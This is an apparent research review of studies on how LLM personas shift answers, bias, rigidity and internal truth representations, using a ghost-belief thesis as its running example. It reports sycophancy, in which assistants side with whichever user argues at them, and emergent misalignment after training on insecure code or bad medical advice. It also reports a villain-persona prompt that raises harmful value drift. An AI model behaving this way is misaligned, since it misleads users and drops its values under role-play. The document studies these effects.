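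In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) accounted for differences between questions by measuring how far each cue moved an answer from the model's answer with no cue. They used 14.8 million prompts about health, pay and the law to test three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Their cues included dialect, names, statements and earlier conversations.

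The shifts correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users given the same kind of cue, but at only about 0.66 between users of the same race given different kinds of cue. The kind of cue therefore affected the answers more than the user's race did. GPT-5.2's legal advice favoured Black users with some cues and White users with others. The team attributes such conflicts partly to how strongly the model connects a cue with a group, and partly to other features of the text. For example, writing a question in African American English changes its grammar as well as what it suggests about the user.

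### Rewording the ghost and political studies

Heemskerk used five persona introductions, some more forceful than others. One asks for answers in "strict accordance" with the identity. In follow-up tests, the choice of introduction significantly affected stance but not rigidity. The thesis gives no figures for either result, and the lack of a significant effect doesn't show that wording has no effect on rigidity.

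The wording of the introduction is less of a problem for the trait comparisons because every fully specified persona received all five introductions. An introduction that raises every persona's belief by the same amount can't create a gap between devout and non-religious personas. It could distort the gap only if it affected some personas more than others, as happened in Gupta's reasoning tests, where one instruction was especially damaging to the disabled persona's performance.

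The belief question, by contrast, had only one wording, and Heemskerk recommends using several equivalent questions in future work.

The thesis also used direct instructions and explicitly stated traits, and it tested Llama 3.3 70B, one of the two models that produced the most marked words in the study by Lutz and colleagues. The gender-diverse persona was the only one for which the model explained its view of ghosts through gender. Lutz and colleagues found the same focus on gender in self-descriptions by non-binary personas, and it was less common when prompts used names or an interview format. Heemskerk's result may therefore reflect the label as much as what the model associates with gender-diverse people.

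Bernardelle and colleagues tested whether their political results held up when they reordered the answer options and rephrased the prompt. They combined several measures of change into a stability score, where a higher score means steadier results. These are the scores for five of their seven models.

| Model | Options reordered | Prompt rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.925 | 0.677 |
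| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.894 | 0.800 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.886 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.803 | 0.643 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.712 | 0.800 |

Larger models generally answered more consistently when the options changed order, although the small Zephyr model was more consistent than Llama 3.3 70B. Larger models had no such advantage under rephrasing. A model that passes a test with reordered options may therefore still be sensitive to wording.

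Rephrasing the persona prompt matters more when the effect under study is small. It moved Llama 3.1 70B's average position by about 0.5 points on the social axis, compared with a 7-point shift from a right-authoritarian label. But it moved Mistral 7B by 1.5 points, more than the 1.25-point shift from the left-libertarian label.

Zhou and colleagues found that persona effects measured with one prompt wording can poorly predict a model's answers under another. They estimated how much training had strengthened or weakened the effects of 57 persona attributes, such as risk tolerance, then reworded the prompt. In all six pairs of models they tested, estimates made with the new wording predicted answers better than the original estimates did, even after the team rescaled the originals. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt often worsened the predictions less.

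The old and new estimates had looked almost identical, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. When the team removed their shared average, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. The shared average was large enough to hide the disagreement, as in the doctor example.

### What a claim of bias has to survive

A gap between two groups should be larger than the differences that rewording causes within one group. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) includes a good example of this check. The study measures whether models decide for or against a person in a moral dilemma when given a demographic description of that person. It repeated the test on six models with three other wordings, keeping the dilemmas and descriptions the same, and the imbalance in decisions remained.

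Rewording the persona prompt often changes the size of an effect but not its direction. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compares advice from models playing native speakers of 12 languages with advice written in those languages. The main differences had the same direction under three wordings of the persona, but their size and significance varied. A researcher with results like these can claim that a bias exists but shouldn't treat the estimate from a single wording as its size.

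*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that rewording the instruction to answer as the persona had only a modest effect. The wording of the persona descriptions mattered mainly when it guarded against associations the model might otherwise add.

The gap should also appear under more than one kind of cue, including one found in ordinary use, such as a name or an earlier conversation. If it appears only when the prompt states the trait, the claim has to be narrower. The salary results show that models recommend more money to users who say they are older, not to older users in general. The narrower claim can still matter, because people do mention their age.

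A missing gap needs checking too. Before relying on names, the researcher should ask the model which group each one suggests.

The next step for the ghost study would be to give the 108 personas their traits through an interview. The large effect of religiosity would probably remain, but the small effect of gender on rigidity might not.

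## Repetition, stories and counter-arguments as tests of stability

Researchers can test how stable a model's answer is by repeating the question, putting a story before it, or arguing against the answer, instead of asking the model for a rating.

### Asking the same question ten times

In the moral questionnaire that Costa and colleagues gave to 15 models under 100 personas, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, each item had its own prompt and a scale from 0 to 5. The temperature was 0.1. Two measures come from the repeated ratings:

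- Robustness, R, starts with the standard deviation of the ten ratings that one persona gives one item. Averaging these over all personas and items gives σ̄, and R = 1/σ̄.
- Susceptibility, S, starts with each persona's average rating for an item. The standard deviation of those averages across the personas shows how far apart the personas are on that item, and S is the mean of this figure over all the items.

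Suppose there is one item and two personas, and each answers four times. Persona A answers 2, 2, 2, 2 and persona B answers 4, 5, 4, 5. A's standard deviation is 0 and B's is √(4 × 0.5²/3), or 0.58, so σ̄ is 0.29 and R is about 3.5. The personas' averages are 2 and 4.5. Each is 1.25 from the midpoint of 3.25, so S is 1.25. (The first standard deviation divides by the number of ratings minus one, and the second by the number of personas.)

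| Model | Robustness | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.0 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.70 |

If one rating in ten is a point away from the other nine, the standard deviation is 0.32. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score would result if this happened for about 3% of its persona-item combinations and ratings never varied for the rest. DeepSeek V3's score would result if it happened for nearly all of them. So even the least robust models are fairly steady on a six-point scale.

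Because R is the reciprocal of σ̄, it exaggerates small differences between steady models. Halving σ̄ from 0.02 to 0.01 raises R from 50 to 100, while lowering it from 0.30 to 0.29 hardly changes R. Costa and colleagues report that the standard deviation of R across models is 152% of its mean, compared with 13% for S. For σ̄ itself it is about 75%, so even without the reciprocal, models differ much more in how consistently they answer than in how far apart their personas are.

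R also means little unless we know the temperature. If a model scores a rating of 3 one unit above a rating of 4 and rules out all other ratings, then at a temperature of 1 it answers 4 about 27% of the time, and R is 2.3. At 0.1, it answers 4 about once in 22,000 tries, and R is 148, although the model has not changed. At 0, every answer is the same and R is infinite, so we can't use it to assess the ghost personas, which Heemskerk ran at that temperature.

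Some models expose their scores for each possible rating, and Costa and colleagues used these scores to calculate R and S at any temperature without repeated questioning. In five OpenAI models, R fell quickly as the temperature rose, but the models stayed in the same order. Llama 3.3 is an open model, so a researcher could do the same with the seven points of each ghost scale.

### How training changes the two measures

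A model's family, such as Claude, Gemini or GPT, accounts for 96% of the variation in robustness, measured on a logarithmic scale. It accounts for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, which isn't statistically significant. Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a text predictor into an assistant. They attribute susceptibility to pre-training, in which all these models learn from similar text.

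This inference goes beyond the evidence. Models in a family usually share much of their pre-training as well as their post-training, so a family effect could come from either. The result for susceptibility also doesn't show that family is irrelevant. With six families and only 15 models, family would explain about 36% of the variation on average by chance alone, and a real but moderate effect could easily miss statistical significance.

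Costa and Vicente (2026) later tested the inference more directly in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They gave four models extra training on code with security flaws, which is known to make models behave badly on unrelated tasks. As a control, they trained copies of the same models on secure code. They then repeated the moral questionnaire with the same 100 personas.

Training on insecure code raised susceptibility by 70% on average. This increase is larger than the gap between the least and most susceptible of the original 15 models, so pre-training doesn't permanently determine susceptibility. It may still largely determine susceptibility when later training is harmless, because such training seems to have much less effect. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-4o's susceptibility rose by 88% after training on insecure code but by only 1% after training on secure code.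 Two Qwen models became slightly less susceptible after training on good medical advice.

Robustness fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code. This supports the idea that later training affects robustness, but most of the loss occurred whether or not that training was harmful.

The experiment also shows that a model can score high on susceptibility without role-playing well. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 73% of its ratings, up from 19%. The personas' answers moved further apart because they became all-or-nothing. None of the models did detectably worse on a general knowledge exam, so they hadn't simply lost their general abilities.

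A low R can likewise come from many small changes in ratings or a few complete reversals. After secure-code training, when a persona's ratings of an item varied at all, they usually differed by a single point. After insecure-code training, GPT-4o gave the same item ratings at least four points apart, as the same persona, in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with none before the training. Studies of belief should report the range of each persona's answers alongside R, because alternating between denying and affirming that ghosts exist matters far more than alternating between 5 and 6.

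### Reading a ghost story first

Heemskerk tested whether a story would change the personas' beliefs. The stories came from 49 first-person accounts posted on a Reddit forum, and the prompt presented each one as another person's experience. The 108 fully specified personas gave 540 pairs of scores without a story and 5,400 after reading one.

| | No story: average (standard deviation) | Story: average (standard deviation) | Cohen's d |
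|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 5.13 (1.49) | 4.81 (1.72) | 0.19 (p < 0.001) |
| Self-rated rigidity | 4.79 (1.52) | 4.71 (1.53) | 0.05 (p = 0.28) |

The stories slightly lowered belief in ghosts and barely changed rigidity. Heemskerk had reason to expect the opposite, since people often become more open to an idea after hearing a story about it. One explanation in the thesis is that presenting the story as someone else's anecdote may have prompted the model to assess it critically, as hearsay. Heemskerk suggests presenting the stories as the persona's own experience, as scientific evidence or as legend to see whether the effect changes.

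The stories may also have changed the question. Heemskerk used them partly to establish what "ghost" means without imposing a definition. A devout persona might affirm spirits in general but doubt a stranger's story about footsteps in the attic, so its score could fall without any change in its view of the afterlife.

The experiment also lacks a control story. If an account of an ordinary train journey lowered belief by the same amount, the cause would be the extra text and not its content.

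The small p-value for stance overstates the evidence, because the test again treats every answer from the same persona as independent. With one answer per persona in each condition, the same gap would give a p of about 0.15. But the same personas appear in both conditions, so comparing each persona with itself would be a more sensitive test. It would also show whether individual personas moved more than the small average drop suggests. The spread of stance scores grew after the stories, as we would expect if some personas moved up while others moved down.

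### Arguing against the answer

A counter-argument gives the model a reason to change its answer, rather than an experience as a story does. Bilgin and colleagues instructed agents to be more or less open-minded, on a scale from 1 to 5, and had them defend a position on 46 ethical cases, such as whether an insurance professional who sells a policy is guilty of bad faith. The instruction worked in all three models, although GPT-4o mini changed its position much less than the others.

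That instruction has a limited effect. In a further experiment, every agent had the highest level of open-mindedness and debated for four rounds. On the ethical cases, Phi-4 changed its position in 35% of debates against one opponent, Llama 3.3 in 15% and GPT-4o mini in none. Against four opponents, the figures were 47%, 8% and 1%. Only Phi-4 fits well with Bilgin and colleagues' conclusion that peer pressure grows with the size of the group, since Llama changed its position less often against four opponents than against one.

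They also ran debates on exam questions, in which agents started from the right answer and opponents argued for a wrong one. With three opponents, the agents changed their answer in 1% to 15% of debates. Since the agents were right to hold out here, counting how often a persona changes its position measures rigidity only if the researcher also knows how good the arguments were. An open-minded persona should still reject most bad arguments, but a dogmatic one rejects good arguments too.

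Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *PReSS*, tested political opinions without assigning the models any level of open-mindedness. They gave 12 models 19 economic statements from the Political Compass Test, each presented alone, with a supporting argument and with a counter-argument. The models answered in their own words, and a program classified each answer as agreement or disagreement. A stance counted as stable if it stayed the same when the arguments were added.

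In the main test, which used no personas, about 52% of left-leaning models' stances were unstable, compared with 42% for right-leaning models. Stability varied a lot between topics. The stance of Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 3B never changed on some statements but did change on most others. A single rigidity score for a model or persona would hide such differences. For example, a faith healer persona might never change its view on the afterlife but be easy to persuade about a particular haunted house.

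Some of this instability may arise because the model tends to agree with any statement it is given, rather than because the argument persuades it. The counter-argument prompt negates the statement as well as arguing against it, so a model with this tendency will appear to have changed its position. Presenting the negated statement without an argument would show how often this happens.

Kabir and colleagues then told the models to answer as a left-leaning or right-leaning person. They counted a model as faithful to its original position on a topic if it never held stable stances in both directions. By this measure, Llama 2 13B was faithful on 95% of topics, and most other models on more than half. The measure is generous because it counts a model as faithful even if it adopts the opposite view as instructed but abandons it when challenged. The result therefore shows that a short political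 label rarely produces a stance that the model will defend, but the label may still have an effect. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the audit by Bućan and colleagues, in which personas accounted for most of the variation in political answers. That audit also used longer personas and newer models, and it did not challenge the models' answers.

*PReSS* also tests whether models give way more often on statements where their responses vary most. The team had each model respond to each statement 20 times and grouped the responses by meaning. The probability that a randomly chosen unstable stance had more varied responses than a randomly chosen stable one ranged from 54% to 78%, depending on the model, where 50% is chance. Kabir and colleagues call the relationship strong, but in some models it is barely better than chance. Repetition is an easy way to find beliefs that might be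 weak, but it can't replace testing them with counter-arguments.

### The same arguments, with people and with models

How easily a persona should change its view depends on how easily people change theirs. For *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view and the other had not. Eight models then played the poster and judged each reply separately.

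The models did little better than chance. The best, GPT-5.5, matched the human outcome for 58.9% of replies. Since half of the replies had succeeded, guessing would match about 50%. Its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.589 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.18. The lowest kappa was 0.08, for GPT-4o mini. Agreement on unseen posts may be lower, because these posts come from a collection published in 2016 and the models may have seen some of them in training.

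Some models were persuaded too rarely and others too often. GLM-4.7 wrongly rejected a successful reply in 31% of its judgements and wrongly accepted a failed one in 13%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 8% and 38%. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict, as observers, how the poster would react, all eight became more resistant to persuasion, and Gemini's error rates nearly reversed, to 38% wrongly rejected and 9% wrongly accepted.

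A persona's apparent open-mindedness may thus depend on whether the prompt instructs the model to be the person, as Heemskerk's prompts did, or to predict the person's responses, as the conspiracy study's did. The same counter-argument could have very different effects in the two set-ups.

People and models were both persuaded more often by longer replies and by replies with links. Both were harder to persuade when the original post used more definitive words, such as "certainly" and "nothing". Counting such words in a persona's explanation of its belief is therefore a promising way to measure rigidity without asking the persona to rate itself.

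People favoured replies that brought in new material, whereas models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Purely emotional replies persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24% of the time. This comparison is weak because only 1% of replies were purely emotional, but it is consistent with the ghost experiment, in which moving accounts of hauntings did not raise belief.

Some concessions have little to do with the argument. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user discuss 38 topics with 13 assistants in five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. The user supported the claim in one conversation and opposed it in another, so the personas belonged to the user, not the assistant. When the user asked for the assistant's opinion, the median assistant sided with the user in both conversations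 on 50% of topics. When the user argued without asking for an opinion, that rose to 79%.

An assistant that ends up supporting both sides of a question hasn't weighed the arguments and found one side better. A study of ghost personas should therefore include arguments both for and against ghosts. If a medium persona becomes more doubtful after an argument against ghosts and more certain after one for them, it might be responding to reasons or just agreeing with the user. Adding deliberately bad arguments on each side would help distinguish the two.

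### The same persona in different tasks

A belief that appears on a questionnaire may disappear when the persona writes freely. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five models personas defined by happiness, occupation, personality or politics. Each persona filled in surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, answered single questions and took part in short chats. GPT-4o judged which traits were visible in the text from every task except the surveys.

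The team measured consistency with entropy, defined as −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log k, where P(x) is the share of answers that receive label x and k is the number of possible labels. It is 0 when every answer has the same label and 1 when the labels are evenly split. With two possible labels, a "happy" persona that sounds happy in nine answers out of ten has an entropy of 0.47.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the average entropy was 0.07 for happiness, 0.23 for occupation, 0.27 for personality and 0.40 for politics. Happiness affects the tone of almost any text, but a persona's economic views rarely come up when someone asks what music it likes. The team treated answers with no visible trait as if the label were random, so much of the apparent inconsistency comes from these answers rather than from contradictory ones.

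In surveys, essays and posts, the models were generally more consistent about traits in the prompt than about other traits, but in single questions and chats the difference was not significant. This is partly because models tend to sound happy, agreeable and conscientious without being told to, and fill in other traits from stereotypes. Qwen2.5 32B made the economist sound more introverted than the other occupations, so for that model the answer to the question in the title is roughly yes.

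A study that relies on one kind of task can miss beliefs that the task doesn't bring out. A persona that believes in ghosts and scores 7 for stance may never mention them in an essay about its childhood home, but that wouldn't show that it had dropped the belief. A better test would set a task in which the belief matters, such as advising a friend who hears footsteps at night, and then compare the advice with the stance score.

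### Long conversations and long documents

The chats in that study were slightly more consistent than the single questions, probably because a second reply gave the persona more room to show its traits. Longer exchanges can make personas less consistent. Kabir and colleagues cite work by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which models that played an opposing ideology drifted back towards their own tendencies as a debate went on.

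Even without a persona, an assistant's stated beliefs change as text builds up in its context. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, researchers asked models for their opinions, gave them a task, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 55% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 25%. The GPT-5 figure shouldn't be taken as a general rate, because the team chose safety questions on which models already disagreed.

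The models also shifted when nobody was trying to persuade them. After reading up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, Grok 4 changed 27% of its answers on political questions, and GPT-5 changed 14%. The answers mostly moved towards the politics of the text. Online research on the same figures had less effect, possibly because the research tool kept only short extracts and summaries.

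AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by one of the researchers, describes Grok 4 as having been "trained on" the conservative texts. In the experiment, the texts were only in the model's context, so a new conversation would start without them. The summary adds that more capable models often shift more. This is true of GPT-5 in debate, but it shifted less than Claude Sonnet 4 after reading, so capability can't be the whole explanation.

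The researchers blanked out the sentences most relevant to each question to find out what in the texts caused the shift. In this smaller test, Grok 4 still changed its answer in 90% of cases when 200 sentences were missing from the conservative texts. It seems to have responded more to the general outlook of the text than to particular facts or arguments. If ghost stories work the same way, their tone and framing could matter more than their evidence, as Heemskerk suspected.

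During persuasion, stated beliefs changed in the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation continued. Asking a persona for its belief after one counter-argument may therefore capture most of the change in what it says but miss later changes in what it does. For conservative texts, longer reading generally produced larger shifts, so a belief that stays the same after one short story might still change after a book.

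### Whether self-rated rigidity predicts resistance

None of these studies tests whether a persona that rates itself as more dogmatic is harder to persuade. Bilgin and colleagues come closest, because they gave their agents a personality questionnaire at each assigned level of open-mindedness. The table shows the open-mindedness scores, out of 100.

| Assigned level | Llama 3.3 | Phi-4 | GPT-4o mini |
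|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 30 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 47 | 17 | 36 |
| 3 | 77 | 40 | 57 |
| 4 | 72 | 53 | 57 |
| 5 (highest) | 71 | 56 | 53 |

At the lower levels, agents' self-ratings rose along with their likelihood of changing position. Above level 3, Llama's and GPT-4o mini's self-ratings levelled off or fell, although agents at higher levels were still more likely to change their position. At levels 4 and 5, Llama's self-ratings for open-mindedness were higher than Phi-4's, but Phi-4 changed its position more often.

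This evidence is indirect for two reasons. The questionnaire measures a broad personality trait, and Bilgin and colleagues don't claim that it captures open-mindedness in the ordinary sense. The agents had also been told how open-minded to be, so that instruction could have raised both the self-rating and the rate of belief change without either one predicting the other. In the ghost study, by contrast, the model had to infer a persona's rigidity from its role or traits.

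Heemskerk's existing data would allow a first test of whether the rigidity score predicts resistance to the stories. Each of the 108 personas has a rigidity score from before the stories and stance scores from before and after. If the prediction holds, the stances of personas with high rigidity scores should change less. The analysis would have to compare personas with similar starting stances, because the stance score of a persona that already denies ghosts completely can't fall further.

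A stronger test would replace the stories with arguments of known quality for and against ghosts, collect the rigidity scores in a separate conversation, and record the probability of each rating. If devout and non-religious personas were persuaded equally often by equally good arguments against their views, the large gap between their rigidity scores would reflect what the model associates with devout people rather than how firmly it holds a belief when playing one.

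## Whether a persona changes what the model represents as true

Persuasion tests show whether a model keeps a persona's answer when presented with counterarguments, but not whether it represented that answer as true beforehand. Sturgeon and colleagues used truth probes to investigate this in Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Qwen 3 8B.

### How a truth probe works

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). A truth probe uses these numbers to separate true statements from false ones. Sturgeon and colleagues built theirs in four steps:

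1. They took 800 true and 800 false statements from a public dataset.
2. They gave the model each statement and recorded the activation at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence.
3. They fitted a logistic regression, which gives every number in the activation a weight. The raw score is s = w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The fitting makes s high for true statements and low for false ones, with a penalty on large weights so that the probe doesn't just memorise the 1,600 examples.
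4. They rescaled the scores with (s − F)/(T − F), where F is the average raw score of false statements and T is that of true ones. A typical falsehood then scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1.

For example, if F is −4 and T is 6, a new statement with a raw score of 1 gets 0.5, halfway between false and true. Individual statements can score below 0 or above 1.

The probe makes mistakes. At layer 30 of Llama, it ranked a random true statement above a random false one about 85% of the time when tested on a kind of statement it hadn't been trained on. In Llama's shallower layers, a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance once the statements were inside a chat message, so the team mainly relies on the deeper layer 56.

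### Beliefs that a character would have held

To test a persona's beliefs, researchers need to know what the person would have believed and what is true. Both are fairly clear for historical characters. The study uses ten real people, from Herodotus to Richard Nixon, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements of each kind in this table, which uses Darwin as an example.

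| | Darwin would accept | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| False today | An invisible ether carries light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of false statement. They cover the same topics, and their average scores were nearly the same before the model had a persona. If the gap between those averages grows afterwards, the persona is the likely cause.

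Sturgeon and colleagues gave the models these personas in four ways:

- **System prompt:** a description of the character's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- **In-context facts:** up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, in the first person and without a name. This method comes from *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*.
- **Fine-tuning:** extra training on 300 answers that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in character.
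- **Character training:** a longer process based on a written account of the character's voice and world-view. The model learns to prefer in-character answers to its usual ones, then trains on self-descriptions written as the character.

The team reports how well Llama adopted its roles under three methods, and it did well with two of them, system prompts and fine-tuning. With a system prompt, Llama gave the character's identity every time it was asked for details such as its name or birthplace. Its answers to broader questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, scored 59 out of 100 for being in character. With fine-tuning, it gave the character's identity 98% of the time and scored 87 on the broader questions.

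With 32 in-context facts, the two figures were only 50% and 30%, because the model usually identified famous characters but never adopted some obscure ones. Berczi, who worked on this method, says models infer that the user wants them to adopt a persona, so the result is "largely role-play".

### The protection gap

Giving the model a persona lowered the probe's scores for every kind of statement, including plain truths. That makes a drop in any one score hard to interpret on its own, so the team compared the size of the drop across different kinds of statement. This table shows the changes at layer 30 of Llama, in raw probe units.

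| Kind of statement | System prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| False, but the character would accept it | −0.91 | −0.07 |
| False, and the character would reject it | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| True, and the character would accept it | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| Simple truths of any era | −2.38 | −2.55 |

The protection gap is the change in the first row minus the change in the second. For the system prompt, it is −0.91 − (−1.88), or 0.97. At layer 56, the gap was 0.86 for the system prompt and 0.93 for fine-tuning, and it was positive for all 15 personas under both methods. The values for the persona's false beliefs therefore fell less than those for other falsehoods.

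A persona's false beliefs can lose less ground without the model representing them as true. After fine-tuning, these beliefs scored 0.43 on the scale from 0 to 1, only 0.05 higher than before, while truths that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. The system prompt's effect was also small. On Qwen 3 8B, it produced a protection gap of 0.033 on the same scale, and only 9 of the 15 personas had a positive gap.

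Some of the gap may have little to do with the particular character. At layer 30 of Llama, 32 facts about the right person produced a gap of 0.88, but the same number about the other characters produced 0.67, and general encyclopaedia facts produced 0.33. The gap was also positive for personas whose identity the model never took on. Biographical details from the past may make the model treat old ideas in general a little more favourably. But on Qwen, only facts about the right person had this effect.

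Under the lighter methods, the personas also didn't lead the models to reject modern knowledge. Sturgeon and colleagues found no sign that a persona weakened the model's representation of truths the character would have denied, such as continental drift for Darwin, more than its representation of other truths. They suggest that a model may more easily represent what a character would endorse than everything the character would reject. The two sets of true statements weren't closely matched by topic, so this result is less certain than the protection gap.

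### How much character training changes

Character training lowered the scores of truths that the character would have rejected, most clearly in Llama. For the persona's false beliefs, the team also reports a shift towards truth of 0.124 in Llama and 0.089 in Qwen. These figures may not be comparable with the 0.05 for fine-tuning, because the main text describes them as rises in the score but the appendix lists the 0.089 as a protection gap.

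The size of the effect also depends on the probe. Training can change the direction in a model's activations that separates truth from falsehood, so a probe made for the original model may no longer match it. The table shows Qwen's protection gaps with the original probe and with a new one fitted to each trained model.

| Method | Original probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.033 | Not needed |
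| In-context facts | 0.033 | Not needed |
| Fine-tuning | 0.089 | 0.047 |
| Character training | 0.050 | 0.089 |

Whether fine-tuning or character training shows the larger gap depends on which of the two probes is used. For Llama at layer 56, the estimate for character training is 0.04 with the original probe, 0.20 with a refitted probe, and 0.39 with the original probe's direction but recalculated averages for true and false statements. All three estimates are positive, so character training probably changes what the model represents as true, but the size of the change is hard to determine.

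### Defending a claim and reasoning from it

Sturgeon and colleagues also ran two behavioural tests, adapted from Anthropic's published framework for measuring how deeply a model holds facts that researchers have trained into it. In the first test, the conversation shows the model already stating the persona's false belief, and the user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A second model judges whether the persona stands by the claim, and hedging doesn't count as standing by it. In the second test, the user asks a question whose answer depends on whether the claim is true.

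| Training (Llama 3.3 70B) | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Training on bad medical advice | 56% | 82% |

The team plots the rates for system prompts and in-context facts but doesn't give the numbers. Defence became more common with heavier methods, so the rate for system prompts should be no higher than the 14% for fine-tuning.

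A persona can back down without dropping its role. When challenged about the ether, the fine-tuned Darwin replied that he was no physicist and shouldn't have spoken with such certainty. This could be good role-play, because Darwin's prompt describes him as modest and willing to admit uncertainty. But role-played modesty can't explain the whole result, because the fine-tuned personas defended their true assertions 65% of the time.

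Fine-tuned personas were more likely to defend statements with higher probe scores. They defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above. But the correlation was only 0.21, so the probe score is a poor guide to whether a persona will defend any particular claim.

The last row of the table is a check that these instruments can detect a large change. Training on bad medical advice has the same kind of broad effect as the insecure-code training that Costa and Vicente used. It moved falsehoods that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible for them by 0.28 towards truth, more than five times the effect of fine-tuning on a character. The small effect of role-play is therefore unlikely to result from an insensitive probe.

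However, this model also defended false claims on harmless subjects where the probe's output had barely changed. So a model can become more resistant to counter-argument without a matching change in what it represents as true. If a faith healer persona refused to give up its belief in ghosts, that would be evidence of rigidity, but not evidence that the model represents ghosts as real.

### Whether the probe measures truth or plausibility

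True statements tend to be more plausible than false ones and to fit better with other text, so a probe might detect these properties instead of truth. The personas' false beliefs scored 0.43 after training, up 0.05 from about 0.38, which was already well above the score of a typical falsehood. Many of these beliefs had been respectable scientific theories, so the probe may have scored them higher because they sound reasonable.

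Sturgeon and colleagues reply that what a character would endorse is represented separately from truth. They trained another probe to distinguish falsehoods the character would accept from those it would reject, and its direction was nearly at right angles to the truth probe's. When they removed this direction from the activations of the character-trained models, 61% of the protection gap remained in Llama and 78% in Qwen. They also found that the amount by which fine-tuning raised a statement's score helped predict whether the persona would defend it, which plausibility can't explain if it stays the same before and after training.

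These checks show that the probe measures more than what the character would say. But it may still partly measure how plausible a sentence is in context, since a sentence about the ether is more likely to appear after a description of Victorian England. If so, the persona changes what the model represents as true even less than the figures suggest. This possibility therefore weakens the claim that a persona protects its false beliefs more than it weakens the claim that role-play is shallow.

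### Keeping the identity but not the belief

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Personascope*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that a system prompt can produce a deeper persona than fine-tuning. Their 30-item test gives two main scores from 0 to 1. Adoption depth measures how firmly the model speaks as the persona, even when asked to step out of character. Value drift measures how far its behaviour moves towards harm. These are the scores for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books.

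| How the model received the persona | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 in-context facts | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt with "You are Lord Voldemort" only | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| System prompt that also asks for answers in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The two studies are compatible because Berczi and colleagues press the model to give up its identity, while Sturgeon and colleagues press it to give up a claim. The Darwin persona kept its identity but gave up the claim. *Personascope* doesn't measure the model's internal activity, and its value drift score mostly covers refusals and harmful opinions. The Marie Curie persona scored close to zero on drift because she is a benign character, so her score doesn't show whether the model took on her outdated scientific beliefs.

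In the last two rows, an instruction to answer in character more than tripled value drift compared with the name alone. This is relevant to the ghost study because Heemskerk's prompts also went beyond naming a role, and one told the model to mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities. With only the label "spiritual medium", the model might still sound like a medium but adopt less of a medium's belief.

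Adoption depth also depends on the model. With a system prompt for Voldemort, Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.96 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.35. A persona study on Claude could therefore fail to get the model to adopt the persona, and then it couldn't test whether the persona changes what the model believes.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* separates a persona's belief from the model's own more directly. The researchers wrote about 20,000 documents saying that Qwen3 believes something false, such as a minor error in biochemistry, and that the belief is mistaken. With some of the documents in its context, the model could report that Qwen3 held the belief but didn't adopt it. After training on the documents, the model adopted the belief moderately if the system prompt called it Qwen3, and less if the prompt called it Claude.

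If training had simply changed what the model takes to be true, the error should have appeared equally under both names. This happened for one belief, the popular myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. In most other cases the error depended on the role, and the model rarely adopted errors that could harm the user, such as the claim that a toxic substance was safe. The researchers conclude that the model mostly doesn't behave as though it is predicting a separate character, which they consider a negative result. They also note that the model may have treated "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to act as the documents described.

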